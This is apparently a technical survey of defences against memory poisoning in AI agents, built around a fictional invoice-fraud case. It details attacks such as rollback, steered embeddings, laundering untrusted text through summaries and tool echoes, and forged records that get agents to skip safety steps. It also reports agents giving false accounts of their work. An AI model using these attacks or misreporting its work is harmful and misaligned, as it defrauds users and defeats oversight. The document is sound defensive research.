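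An attacker can get around the tombstone by restoring a backup from the day before. Every signature in the backup is genuine, and every entry matches the root from that day. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) defines this kind of rollback as returning a system to an authentic but outdated or forked state. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested a similar problem with signed bundles of documents for offline devices. Verification caught an altered passage and an edited manifest, but a weaker check accepted six other bad bundles, including an outdated one, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key.

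The usual defence is a counter that only goes up. *Opal* (2026), a private memory system for personal assistants, computes a keyed hash over the counter and the current Merkle roots, and each request from the user's device must carry the next number. The storage provider can't hold the only copy of the counter, because it could restore an old counter along with the old memory. Even with a counter, a device without a trusted clock can't tell whether someone is withholding newer updates, though it can refuse anything older than what it already has.

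Keys need to be replaced periodically. Sharma recommends a new HMAC key every 30 to 90 days, but this invalidates all earlier memories, which defeats much of the purpose of long-term memory. The company could keep the old key to check earlier memories, but anyone who had stolen it could keep forging memories with old dates. Signatures are better because the company can destroy the old private key and keep the public key for checking.

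A stolen key is harder to deal with than a routine key replacement. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a scheme for authorising agents' actions, lets old and new keys overlap for up to seven days in a normal rotation. After a theft, it revokes the key at once, and everything signed with that key becomes invalid as soon as the verifier learns of the revocation. Until then, the verifier can't tell the thief's signatures from genuine ones. A Merkle log can limit the damage if an auditor saved its root before the theft. The company can then keep every entry under that root, because those entries were logged before the thief had the key.

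### Signed text with the wrong search vector

Agents usually find memories by comparing embeddings, so an attacker who controls an entry's embedding can influence when the agent retrieves it. Sharma's tag doesn't cover the embedding, so an intruder who could edit stored embeddings could change which genuine notes the agent retrieves without invalidating any tag. Sharma's threat model excludes edits to existing entries, but a real intruder might well be able to make them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) recommends signed embeddings, among other defences, and *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing each embedding together with its source.

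The signer could still have supplied a misleading embedding. An insider could sign a harmless note about delivery times and attach an embedding that ranks the note first whenever someone asks for Halden's bank details. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied this problem in *Signed but Steerable*. A verifier can recompute the embedding from the text and compare the two, but different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so the check has to allow some tolerance, which an attacker can exploit.

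They work out how much it is worth to an attacker who knows the question. For each question, the margin is the angle by which the correct document beats its closest rival. If the check accepts embeddings up to a certain angle from the recomputed one, the attacker can turn the rival by that angle towards the question. So, for a minimum accepted cosine similarity τ,

share of questions exposed = share with a margin below arccos τ

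On a standard set of questions, the median margin was only 5.2° with one embedding model and 7.4° with another. Requiring a similarity of 0.999 still allows a turn of 2.6°, which exposed 25% of questions with the first model and 17% with the second. A tolerance wide enough for a model running in low-precision arithmetic exposed at least 98%. These figures cover only questions for which the correct document normally ranks first.

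In a full test on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a note claiming the requested information was unavailable. With the wide tolerance, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With the 0.999 threshold, it was 74%, because a turn of 2.6° rarely brought an unrelated note into the results.

Many databases compress embeddings, so a check has to tolerate compression error too. On one compressed index of 57,638 documents, all 60 tampered embeddings passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the targets. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis fix this by having the verifier compress its own recomputed embedding, compare the two compressed versions, and store its own. This caught all 60 and rejected no untampered embeddings in their samples.

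An ordinary agent memory receives entries one at a time, so the simpler option is for trusted code to compute each embedding itself and never accept one from the writer. The problem mostly affects large imports, where publishers have a good reason to supply the embeddings. On the Raspberry Pi, embedding 950 passages took almost 29 minutes, while checking a bundle's signature and hashes took 4.4 milliseconds.

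### How signatures perform on their own

Three groups of researchers tested signatures without any further defence. Whether the attack succeeded depended almost entirely on how the false entry got in.

| Test | How the false entry got in | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, signatures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Written directly to the database, without the key | 93–100% | 0% |
| Sharma | Entered by a legitimate user | 93–100% | 93–100% |
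| Ouyang and Hou | Written by an unregistered writer | 100% | 0% |
| Ouyang and Hou | Saved by the agent itself | 100% | 100% |
| Rahman and Kim, two GPT models | Written by a hijacked but authorised component | 99–100% | 99% |
| Rahman and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | Written by a hijacked but authorised component | 44% | 44% |

Sharma's tests used the 15 false company policies described earlier. The signature check stopped every unsigned entry, including the fluent ones that had got past the text filters, and the agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the check. The code discards unsigned entries before the model can read them, so the result should hold for any model, provided that the key stays secret and every read goes through the check.

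For attacks by a legitimate user, the differences between 93% and 100% mean little, because each figure comes from only 15 trials and a single different outcome would change it by almost seven percentage points. Sharma also ran a more realistic version in which the attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent itself wrote and signed the false entry. The entry reached the pool of retrieved memories in all 150 trials, and without a defence the attack succeeded in 65.3% of them. Sharma adds a second component to deal with such entries, which takes a vote over random samples of the memory.

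Rahman and Kim's figures are for the reworded forgeries described earlier. Their threat model gives the attacker control of a component that can write to memory, such as a plugin, so the forgeries carry valid signatures and the signature check could not detect them. The same check would have stopped an intruder who had access to the database but no key. Ouyang and Hou used scripted agents that behave identically every time, so their percentages show whether the mechanism works but not how often a real agent would be fooled.

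They also tested live models on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on agents that use tools. They set up the agent to trust whatever its tools returned. The attack succeeded on all six tasks, both without a defence and with signatures. AgentDojo has no lasting memory, so this was hardly a fair test of signed storage, but it shows that signing can't help when hostile text arrives through an approved tool.

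Saidi added 500 false passages to MutMem, five for each of 100 questions, and the system admitted and signed them all. Without a separate system to label suspicious entries, at least one false passage appeared among the top five results for 94 of the questions, and accuracy was 40%, compared with 71% on clean memory. Turning on the labelling system removed the false passages from the results, although Saidi had calibrated it on the same 100 questions. The labels depend on patterns in the text, so an attacker who knew those patterns might be able to avoid them.

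Signing is still worth doing, especially when a third party hosts the memory. It adds little overhead and stops attackers who insert entries straight into the store, like the one in AgentPoison. But it failed when Ouyang and Hou tested a case much like the Halden fraud, in which an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. The summary had a valid signature from a trusted writer, and nothing in the signature-only system still linked it to the vendor's document, so the system trusted it and sent the email the attacker wanted.

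## Can trust labels survive when an agent rewrites what it read?

If the system had marked the vendor's document as untrusted and copied that label to the agent's summary, code in front of the email tool could have blocked the attacker's email. A program that copies a file can easily copy its label too, but a language model may read ten texts and write an eleventh without leaving a reliable record of which ones it used. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off: treating everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

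### Three ways to launder a note

Louck describes three ways in which untrusted content can lose its origin without approval from anyone trustworthy:

- **The agent's own summary.** The research agent reads the web page and writes down Halden's new account number in its own words. The note now looks like the agent's own observation.
- **A trusted tool's echo.** The agent passes the page to the company's document converter and stores the result. The text now seems to come from a trusted tool.
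- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker puts the account number on four web pages. The agent stores four notes that agree, and a rule that trusts repeated claims accepts them.

Laundering gets an attack past defences that would have caught the original text, but it doesn't make the attack more persuasive. When Louck tested eight models without a defence, untrusted content led to the attacker's action in 84% of trials if it reached memory directly, 74% after a summary, 68% after a tool echo and 61% with manufactured agreement.

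Summaries very reliably hide where content came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested small and mid-sized open models that condensed observations into memories without tracking sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of the malicious cases produced a memory that presented outside content as the user's history or an established workflow. With Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was 99%, but only 8.3% of those attacks succeeded, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have made this memory look fairly safe.

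Asking the model to mention sources in the memory didn't help. On another set of cases, attacks on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 87% of the time with ordinary summaries and 97% with summaries that named their sources. The label therefore has to be stored outside the text, where the model can't change it, and code has to enforce it.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies a memory that weighs each statement by how much the system trusts the channel it came through. Fifty false statements from a low-trust web channel could not overturn four trusted ones. In a simulated "tool echo", where a trusted tool read the attacker's data and repeated the same statements, the attack succeeded every time. Passing the web channel's low trust on to the tool's output brought the success rate back to 0%, but Singh only simulated this tracking and did not build it.

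### CaMeL, FIDES and labels that end with the session

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and combines the labels whenever the data is combined. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that integrity labels often have just two values, trusted and untrusted. Ordinary code compares the labels with a policy before each tool call, so the result of this check doesn't depend on whether the model treated the text as true.

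Two well-known systems apply this to agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced one of them, FIDES. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES keeps a running label for the planner, the model that chooses the actions. This label combines the labels of everything the planner has seen, and FIDES blocks tool calls that the policy forbids for that label.

On its own, this would be very restrictive, because reading one public page would make the planner's whole context untrusted. FIDES and the other system, CaMeL, avoid this by having a second model read the untrusted text, while the planner sees only references to the results. CaMeL also attaches permissions to individual values and checks them when a value becomes an argument of a tool call. In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES could complete a wide range of tasks with a modest loss of utility.

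If one agent looked up Halden's account and paid the invoice in a single session, either system could recognise that the account number came from a public page. But in the fraud, the research agent saves a note and its session ends. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run, so three weeks later the payment agent would receive an account number with no label. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *ClawMMU*, noting that CaMeL checks arguments only within one execution. Both systems protect what they were designed to, but an agent with long-term memory also needs to store the label with the note.

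*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores each file's trust label in the file system's own record of the file, so a later session can read it. Flowsh errs on the side of distrust. It ignores the order of reads and writes within a command, so reading an untrusted file at the end also affects the labels of files the command wrote earlier.

### How MemLineage passes on distrust

Memlineage, the signed memory system described earlier, extends labels to agents' notes. Each new entry lists its parents, the earlier entries in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry, and the entry's signature covers the weights too.

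Every entry also has a distrust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted sources, 2 for derived from untrusted sources and 3 for external. A new entry's level follows from its parents:

level of new entry = highest level among parents whose weight is above the threshold

Suppose the Halden note has two parents, the public web page (level 3, weight 0.8) and an old company note about paper prices (level 0, weight 0.6). With a threshold of 0.3, both links are strong, so the note gets level 3. If an agent later summarises the note and that link has a weight of 0.7, the summary also gets level 3. When the payment agent proposes a transfer to account 4417, the code traces the number to an entry with an untrusted ancestor and blocks the transfer. The agent can still use the note to answer ordinary questions.

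Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists along any unbroken path of strong links, because each strong link makes the next entry at least as distrusted as the one before it. In practice, the difficulty is getting the weights right. If no parent's weight is above the threshold, the system marks the new entry as trusted, which is what an attacker wants.

The simplest way to set weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. This can't miss a parent that the system knows about, but it spreads distrust to notes that had nothing to do with the untrusted page. Alternatively, a model-based checker can estimate how much each entry influenced the new one. This spreads less distrust, but the checker can underestimate an entry's influence, and an attacker can try to make it do so. Ouyang and Hou also describe, but haven't tested, a method that reads the model's internal attention values.

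### Why longer chains need a lower threshold

An agent may summarise a web page, then summarise the summary, and so on. Ouyang and Hou considered a checker that becomes less confident at each step, so that the weight of the *K*th link is

0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹

They then tested which thresholds allowed the distrust to reach the end of the chain.

| Links in the chain (*K*) | Weight of the last link | Highest tested threshold at which distrust reached the end |
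|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0.343 ≈ 0.309 | Not tested |
| 5 | 0.9 × 0.2401 ≈ 0.216 | 0.10 |

Distrust has to cross every link, and the last link is the weakest. With a threshold of 0.3, distrust would just cross the fourth link, at 0.309, but stop at the fifth, so the fifth summary would count as trusted even though its content came from the web page. A developer who tested only single summaries might choose a threshold of 0.5, and then the third summary would already count as trusted.

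Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five. Any threshold below 0.216 would be low enough according to the formula, but they tested no value between 0.10 and 0.30. The drawback of a lower threshold is that entries with only a slight connection to untrusted content become untrusted too.

The starting value of 0.9 and the decay of 0.7 came from a script. A real checker's confidence might fall faster, more slowly or erratically, so a developer would have to measure it before choosing a threshold. When every link had a weight of 1, distrust reached the end of every tested chain at any threshold below 1.

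### How MemLineage performed

In their main test, Ouyang and Hou ran three attacks on scripted agents.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants an entry | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent saves a poisoned record under its own key | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The agent summarises untrusted content, then acts on the summary | 100% | 100% | 0% |

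In a companion test, MemLineage also allowed all four legitimate workflows, including two that used outside documents to answer harmless questions. Every link in the attack test had a weight of 1, so the results show that the code enforces the rule when the parents are known, but not whether a checker can identify them.

Ouyang and Hou also tried live models on the case with the vendor's document and its summary. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 25% of 20 trials (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). With MemLineage, it never did (0% to 16%). gpt-5.4-mini took the action in 20% of 10 trials without a defence (6% to 51%) and in none with MemLineage (0% to 28%). A third model, gpt-5.2, never attempted the action, so its trials provide no evidence about the defence. For both other models, the intervals with and without MemLineage overlap, and these trials alone couldn't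 establish how well it works.

MemLineage stopped the attacks on all six AgentDojo banking tasks where signatures had failed every time. The number of user tasks the agent could still complete depended on what the system did after refusing a payment.

Ouyang and Hou report three ways to get past their default settings. A note counts as trusted if the agent saves it without recording its untrusted parent, or if the checker gives that parent a weight of 0.2 when the threshold is 0.3. The third way is a long chain of summaries, as in the table above.

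Stricter settings closed all three gaps. One setting blocks any sensitive action that depends on an entry with no parents. It also blocked one of the four legitimate workflows, in which a user had directly stored an instruction to send an email, because an entry that a user writes from scratch has no parents.

### TMA-NM: labels fixed by the channel

Louck objects to lineage because an attacker can make the links disappear. He calls a defence malleable if an attacker can transform an entry to increase what it is allowed to authorise, without approval from a trusted party. He proposes TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable) instead.

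In TMA-NM, the trusted runtime labels each entry by the channel it arrived through, and the label determines how the agent may use the entry. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, while the agent's own notes may only inform one. Outside content may not justify any action, but the agent can still show it to the user along with its source.

Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, however the agent words it. For tool calls, the runtime checks the tool's inputs rather than tracking data inside the tool. The output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every argument and retrieved memory passed to it is trusted. The document converter in the earlier example would therefore return untrusted text.

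Sometimes an agent has a good reason to use an outside value, such as when a supplier has really changed banks. TMA-NM allows this if two independent trusted parties confirm the value, such as an internal supplier registry and a bank. Web pages don't count as confirmation, even if four of them match, because none of them is trusted. Alternatively, the user can authorise the exact action. The authorisation works once and specifies the tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it to pay a different account.

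When the payment agent proposes a transfer, the code does the following:

1. It reads the account number from the proposed payment.
2. It looks for untrusted memory entries that supplied this number. If there are none, it allows the payment.
3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the number. Two are enough to allow the payment.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a fresh authorisation from the user for this payment.
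5. If there is none, it refuses.

The Halden payment would stop at the last step. Unlike a model-based checker, the code needs no extra model call, so the decision takes negligible time.

### What the three theorems establish

Louck wrote a simplified model of an agent's memory in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and used a program to explore every state the model could reach. He states three theorems about it:

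1. Any check that decides from an entry's content, or from a link that can be derived from the content, is malleable, and an attacker can get an untrusted entry to authorise an action. The program found an example with three steps: write, paraphrase and act.
2. If the system doesn't fix the origin when it writes an entry, such an attack is possible.
3. If the system fixes the origin and allows exceptions only through the two routes above, no such attack exists in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

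The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and two required confirmations. Louck also had the program verify that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. He then argues by hand that this reasoning doesn't depend on the number of entries or sessions. The argument is plausible, but there is still no complete machine-checked proof for systems of any size.

The assumptions limit the theorems more than the size does. In the model, paraphrasing an entry can change its content and links but never its origin label. Given that assumption, it's unsurprising that checks based on content and links fail while checks based on origin succeed. In a real agent, something still has to assign a label to each new note, and the runtime must identify what untrusted material went into the note to do that. This is much the same problem as finding the parents in MemLineage.

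Like Sharma's theorem about text filters, the first theorem makes sense only for checks that let ordinary entries through.

### The eight-model benchmark

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on the same eight models. The laundering figures are averages over the three forms of laundering.

| Defence | Direct attack success | Laundering attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
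| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session labels, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks of each type, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2%. All five configurations allowed every legitimate action that had the necessary confirmations. When a legitimate action relied on an outside value that nobody had confirmed, TMA-NM asked the user first.

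In the larger test mentioned earlier, with both blatant and disguised attacks, none of the 4,032 attempts succeeded against TMA-NM, and the agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks, the same as without a defence. Attacks on TMA-NM also all failed when up to eight sessions passed between planting an entry and using it, while attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time.

Louck also tested TMA-NM with parts removed. Without the origin labels, the attack success rate returned to the undefended level, which was 44% for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for those with forged confirmations. Without the two-party rule, the attacks still failed, but utility fell from 96% to 77% because the agents couldn't act on legitimate outside information. Removing the tamper-evident log changed neither attack success nor utility, since the log only helps with later investigation.

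He then connected TMA-NM to Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to rewrite what it stores. The labels survived because TMA-NM keeps them in its own record and doesn't read them back from Mem0's text. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without TMA-NM and in 0% with it (confidence interval 0% to 3.8%). The agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both cases. However, there were only two attack scenarios, each repeated eight times per model.

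### Were the comparisons fair?

Louck wrote simplified rules to represent each kind of defence instead of running MemLineage, CaMeL or FIDES, and those rules largely determined the results.

The content-scoring rule accepted a value if any supporting entry looked harmless or if two entries agreed on it. Laundered entries look harmless by design, so the rule stopped none of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A real model judge did better in the threshold test described earlier. The rule for CaMeL and FIDES assumed that memory was clean, which guaranteed the same result as having no defence.

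The lineage figure has a similar explanation. The 47% in the table is the average of 74%, 68% and 0%, because the rule stopped manufactured agreement completely but did nothing about summaries or tool echoes. It failed on summaries because it treated summarising as removing the link to the web page, and it trusted any entry without such a link. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that MemLineage also trusts entries with no strong parent, but when it gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, paraphrasing doesn't remove the link.

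The lineage rule in the larger test was even less faithful to MemLineage. It let 24.4% of blatant attacks through because it allowed malicious entries to influence actions even when their untrusted origin was correctly recorded. MemLineage refuses sensitive actions that depend on such entries, so this figure is weak evidence of how well MemLineage works.

Louck tried a stricter lineage rule that refused any entry whose origin was unclear. On three models, this cut the success of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. The stronger criticism of lineage is that tool echoes still worked 74% of the time, because the echoed text did come from a trusted tool. To catch an echo, a lineage system must record what went into the tool as well as which tool produced the text, as TMA-NM's rule for tool calls does.

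Louck's view that distrust should follow data through summaries and tools is well supported, but the claim that lineage can't do this has much less support. Louck says that a lineage system with labels bound to origin would count as a form of TMA-NM, and MemLineage with every weight set to 1 and its strict settings on would come fairly close to that.

Hu and colleagues point out that both designs carry labels through memory, but neither withdraws the notes derived from a source that later turns out to be malicious. If the finance team reported the Halden page as a fraud, summaries of the note would remain in memory. Hu and colleagues propose ClawMMU, which they have not yet built. It would give every source a counter that increases when someone revokes the source. A derived note would record the counters of its sources, and the system would stop trusting the note if any of them changed.

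### When the labels themselves are wrong

MemLineage and TMA-NM assume that the trusted runtime labels content correctly when it first arrives. Xu and colleagues measured what happens when the labels are wrong. Their defence, PPMF, gives each claim in a memory no more authority than its least trusted source and requires a recorded confirmation from the user before a high-risk action. With correct labels, it stopped every unauthorised action in their tests.

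In tests with deliberately damaged records, PPMF still stopped every attack when 20% of the source labels were missing, because it treats missing information as untrusted. However, the agents completed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions. Forged labels were more dangerous. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% of the time when 10% of actions were wrongly marked as lower risk.

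Labels can also be wrong without a forger. Suppose a company's supplier database copied Halden's details from the public web page last year. The payment agent looks up Halden in the database, using a request that contains no untrusted data. The database is an approved tool, so TMA-NM would label its answer as trusted. The rule for tool calls only covers inputs that pass through the runtime, so it misses the earlier copying from the web page.

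TMA-NM also has to identify which memory entry supplied a value. In the larger test, Louck did this by matching text, and he notes that an attacker could disguise a value to avoid a match. A model could also assemble an account number from fragments in several entries. Louck suggests attaching labels to individual values, as CaMeL does, but leaves this to future work.

Correct labels can also cause errors, because an untrusted source is sometimes right. In Singh's simulation, true corrections that arrived through a low-trust channel often did not change the agent's beliefs, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. If Halden really had changed banks and announced it on its website, a system like this might keep the old account number.

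### Biased answers

Neither MemLineage nor TMA-NM stops a false memory from influencing an answer when the agent takes no sensitive action. Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defence he tested, including his own. If an employee asks which account Halden uses, the agent may reply that it ends in 4417. TMA-NM would show the source, but the employee might not look at it. If the employee then types the number into a payment request, the number counts as trusted because it comes from the user's own channel.

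Preventing this requires keeping untrusted memories away from the model that writes the answer. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second model that searches the memory but can't use tools. The main model receives only a reference to an untrusted entry and can't read the text until a user or a checker approves that exact text. Jiang and colleagues prove that hidden memories can affect the main model only through what the approval screen displays. They machine-checked the core of the proof for interactions of any length, so their result goes further than Louck's bounded model.

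PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks in which one tool result plants an instruction that activates in a later session. When each of four models checked its own approvals, none of the attacks succeeded. Utility scores ranged from 79 to 90 out of 100, compared with 86 to 96 when the approvals were always correct. The guarantee depends on those approvals, though. If someone approves the note about account 4417, the note becomes trusted, and the agent can then use the number with the same tool again without asking.

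## How can a claim about a past action be checked?

Agents store and exchange many statements about their own work, such as "the source passed validation", "the tests passed" or "the finance team confirmed the account". The wording can't show whether such a statement is true, and an authorised component can sign a false one. But if the action went through the company's own software, that software could have recorded it at the time. Ordinary code can then compare the statement with the record, provided that the agent making the statement couldn't write the record itself.

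Suppose the Halden note had added that the finance team confirmed account 4417 by phone. If the company logs these calls, the code in front of the payment system can search the log for a call about account 4417. If it finds none, it holds the payment until someone makes the call, however convincing the note is.

### Why an agent's word is weak evidence

Agents misreport their work even when nobody attacks them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a review of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the cases of misaligned behaviour.

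Many false reports are partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a new branch in the main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. A log of the agent's actions would show the tests and the push. To find the mistake, someone would also have to compare the push with the task.

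### How PoEM checks a memory

Rahman and Kim designed Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM) to stop the forged records of safety checks described earlier. PoEM keeps a separate ledger of the safety steps that have actually run, and only the trusted code that runs those steps can add to it. PoEM doesn't examine the agent's memory.

Each ledger entry names an action, such as validation, and a subject, such as a particular data source. It also gives the position of the step in the task. The code then calculates a tag that links the entry to the one before:

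tag of entry *i* = HMAC(*K*; action ‖ subject ‖ step ‖ tag of entry *i* − 1)

This is a keyed hash chain like those described earlier, and only the runtime holds the secret key *K*. The first entry uses a fixed starting value because it has no predecessor.

When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, the code does the following:

1. It recalculates the tags. If any of them is wrong, it refuses the skip.
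2. It searches the ledger for an entry with the same action and the same subject.
3. If it finds one, it lets the agent skip the step.
4. Otherwise, it makes the agent carry out the step.

Rewording a forged memory therefore doesn't help the attacker. To get a matching entry, the attacker would have to make the agent validate the source, and the agent would then have completed the safety step.

The entry has no field for the outcome, though, so a validation that found errors would justify skipping validation later just as well as one that found none. A developer would need to either record only successful validations or add the result to the entry.

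### How PoEM performed

Rahman and Kim tested PoEM on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. In each of three scenarios, the attacker wanted the agent to skip a safety step: validating a source before importing a medical record, verifying a claim before answering a question, or asking the user before completing a purchase. None of 300 attacks with reworded forgeries succeeded on any model, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.3%.

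They also compared PoEM with other defences. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Defence | Reworded attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44–100% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL, the wording filter | 43–99% | 66–67% |
| Anomaly filter | 43–85% | 100% |
| Signatures | 44–99% | 98–100% |
| Always repeating the step | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 99–100% |

PoEM's zero in the attack trials follows almost directly from its design. The safety step had never run for the subject in those trials, so the code would override any attempt to skip it. The trials show that the code works as intended, but they provide little evidence of how often a real system would meet the assumptions.

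The same is true of the false blocks. PoEM never blocked a skip that had a genuine ledger entry, in any of the nine combinations of model and scenario. The agent always skipped in eight of the combinations. In the ninth, it skipped in 59 of 60 trials with PoEM and 58 of 60 without it, because of random variation in the model's choices.

An agent that always repeats its safety steps can still finish its tasks, although it does some work twice. Rahman and Kim call this defence useless because it preserves no legitimate skips, and Karamchandani and colleagues also argue that constant revalidation would defeat the purpose of memory. But if a validation takes a second, repeating it is simpler than maintaining a ledger and leaves less to go wrong. PoEM is more useful when the step is slow or expensive, or when it interrupts a person, as a phone call to a supplier would.

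### Attacks on PoEM itself

Rahman and Kim also tried three attacks on the ledger check. They added an entry forged without the key, relied on a genuine entry about a different subject, and planted a memory with the claim that the source was exempt from validation. PoEM stopped all three. A simplified version checked only whether the step had ever run, and it accepted both the forged entry and the entry about another subject, so the tags and the subject field are both necessary.

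No ledger could confirm or refute the claim about an exemption, but PoEM doesn't need to check it. Its rule applies to the decision to skip validation, so the code requires a ledger entry whatever the agent's reason for skipping.

This also means that PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer has put behind the check, which is its main limit. The original Halden note contains no claim that anyone confirmed the account. PoEM would stop the payment if the company required a confirmation for every new account, but otherwise it would have no safety step to enforce.

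### Sending the evidence with a message

PoEM works inside one system. An agent that receives a message from another team or company usually can't search the sender's ledger, so the sender has to attach the evidence to the message. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, Proof-Carrying Messages.

In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the right server. A's signature would show only that A made the claims.

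PCM adds a service called the attesting signer, which holds all the signing keys and which A can't control. A message then goes through these steps:

1. Before using a tool, A sends the proposed call to the signer, which applies the company's policy and may ask a person to approve it.
2. The signer records the calls, approvals and results in a Merkle log that A can't write to.
3. A writes its message and attaches the records that support each claim, with an inclusion proof for each record.
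4. The signer confirms that the message really comes from A and signs all of it, including the evidence.
5. B checks the signature, the proofs and the records, using a public key that it already trusts. It doesn't have to contact A or the signer.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) earlier used signed receipts to catch false claims about tool results. Those receipts use an HMAC, whereas PCM uses public-key signatures so that any receiver can check them.

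### Which records count as proof

If A runs the tests itself and tells the signer that they passed, the signed record shows only that A said so. PCM therefore distinguishes results that the agent reports from results that a separate program, the executor, obtains by running the tool. The signer labels each result according to the connection that delivered it, so A can't change the label by writing "independently executed" in its own report.

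B gives each claim one of three results:

- **Proven** means that the evidence is genuine and that someone other than A wrote a record establishing the claim.
- **Unproven** means that the evidence is missing, comes only from A or doesn't settle the matter.
- **Failed** means that the claim is badly formed, the evidence doesn't verify, or the evidence contradicts or doesn't support the claim.

One failed claim is enough for B to reject the message. If no claim fails but one is unproven, B may accept the message with a warning to treat that claim as A's word. A demonstration of the refund example produced all three outcomes.

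| What A sent | What B did |
|---|---|
| A $120 refund request with evidence of Alice's approval | Accepted it |
| The same request, plus a claim without evidence that the tests passed | Accepted it with a warning |
| A request with one altered record in the evidence | Rejected it |
| A $500 refund request with evidence of Alice's approval | Rejected it, because the limit was $200 |

PCM can check only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a particular server, and that it wrote particular content to a file. Even these need precise rules. For example, the command `pytest || true` runs a set of tests and reports success even if they fail. PCM treats any claim about this command as failed, and accepts only plain commands that start with one of 42 known ways of running tests.

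Approvals are also easy to misuse, because an agent chooses the names of its own tool calls. A could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a request to read a file, get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval as if she had approved the refund. To prevent this, PCM requires three linked records, so that B can see what Alice approved: the proposed call, the request for her approval, and her answer. An intent (a type of request, such as a refund) can also require proof that the approval covers the specific request being made.

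### Grants that can only narrow

Alice's permission is a grant, a signed statement of what an agent may ask for and until when. In the example, it lets A request refunds of up to $200 each on order 81 for one hour. The signer issues a first grant only after a named person approves its exact terms, and a first grant can last at most 24 hours.

If Alice allows it, A can pass a grant on to another agent, but only with equal or tighter limits:

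requests allowed by the new grant ⊆ requests allowed by the old grant

A could give a helper permission for refunds of up to $150 on order 81, but it couldn't raise the limit to $250 or drop the condition about the order, even if it tightened another condition. B rechecks every grant in the chain. When Ghosh simulated a faulty signer that issued 11 grants it should have refused, the receivers rejected them all.

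These grants have two practical weaknesses. PCM has no way to revoke one, so if Alice changes her mind, the grant remains valid until it expires. The limits also apply to each request separately. A could ask for $120 and then for another $120 in a new message, and both would fit the grant. B would have to check its own records to see whether it had already refunded the order.

Like the approvals in PerMIT, a grant is also only as good as the person's decision.

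### The benchmark of 712 lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from a working signer. The tests, file writes, approvals and web requests behind them were real, though the web requests went to a local server. Of the 926 messages, 712 contained lies in 16 classes, including invented events, edited records, replayed messages and widened grants. The labels came from what had happened in each run, not from PCM's verdicts.

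PCM rejected 626 of the lies, accepted 76 with a warning and accepted 10 outright. The 10 make up 1.4% of the lies (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). A receiver that ignored the warnings would have acted on 86 lies, or about 12%, so the 1.4% figure depends on B treating unproven claims with caution.

PCM marked all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven, as intended. It proved 76 of the 78 honest claims that had proper evidence. The other two were claims to have reached a server that answered "404" (page not found). The agent had reached the server, but the log recorded the request as an error, so PCM rejected both messages.

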